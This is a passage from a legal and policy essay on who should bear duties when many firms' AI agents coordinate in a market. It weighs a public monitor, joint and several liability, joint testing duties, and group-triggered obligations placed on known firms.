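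A **public monitor** can redefine the group whenever it changes, whether or not one firm controls the rest. A public body would normally impose duties on others, but a legislature can also require it to monitor the whole group. Its weakness is a lack of information. If researchers have yet to record how different firms' agents coordinate in a live market, a supervisor will probably have to order firms to keep such records before it can monitor anything. Mehta adds that such a powerful coordinator might itself be dangerous, since a government could use it to spy on developers or punish firms it disliked. The proposed protections include legal limits on how officials use the data, court review and an expiry date for the law.

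**Joint and several liability** lets a victim recover the full loss from any one of the firms responsible, which must then seek contributions from the others. The victim doesn't have to prove each firm's share. But Hammond and colleagues explain that someone must first be liable for each agent's actions, which often requires a failure to take reasonable care. If A, B and the banks were all careful, there may be no liability to share. Illinois and New York treat a group of persons acting in concert as one person, but that probably would not cover 400 banks that never agreed to act together.

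A joint duty to test in advance is more promising. Hammond and colleagues suggest that developers may need to test their agents together, and that governments could help when commercial secrecy makes this difficult. Someone would still have to organize the tests, so a joint duty tends to need one of the other addressees as well.

### The case against a composite unit

A skeptic could reply that a composite system is unworkable and unnecessary as a legal unit. The list of members would be out of date by the time the regulator published it. A bank could challenge its inclusion in court on the ground that it had done nothing wrong, and it might be right. It would be simpler to put duties on firms that the law can already identify, such as A, B, the banks and the payment operators, and have a public body monitor the whole system. Mehta's proposal has roughly this structure. Goemans and colleagues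 acknowledge a related worry, that adding new forms of governance too early could overstretch regulators and create an inefficient patchwork. They answer that regulators who wait until rules for models have clearly failed will be unprepared.

The skeptic is right that every workable candidate to bear these duties is a known firm or a public body. Treating the group as a legal person would not give it any knowledge or control that its members lack.

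The claim that monitoring would be enough is less convincing, because a supervisor also needs grounds for giving an order. Suppose it sees that 400 agents would all withdraw money from the same bank, and wants B to limit how fast they can do it. B and each bank have complied with every rule about their own products. If the law lets the supervisor act only against a firm that has broken a rule or is dangerous by itself, it can't order B to slow the withdrawals, even after the run begins. The law would have to let the supervisor base its order on a finding about the group.

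A legislature could therefore let the agents' joint behavior trigger the duties while still placing those duties on known firms. Once the supervisor found that enough agents were likely to react alike, B would have to limit withdrawals across all its customers, the payment operator would have to be able to delay them, and each bank would have to report what its agent was connected to. The supervisor could name the practice instead of listing the members, so a bank would be covered from the day it joined. If all the banks were in one country, its financial regulator would be the obvious supervisor. If they were in several countries, the governments would first have to agree on who could order B to limit withdrawals.
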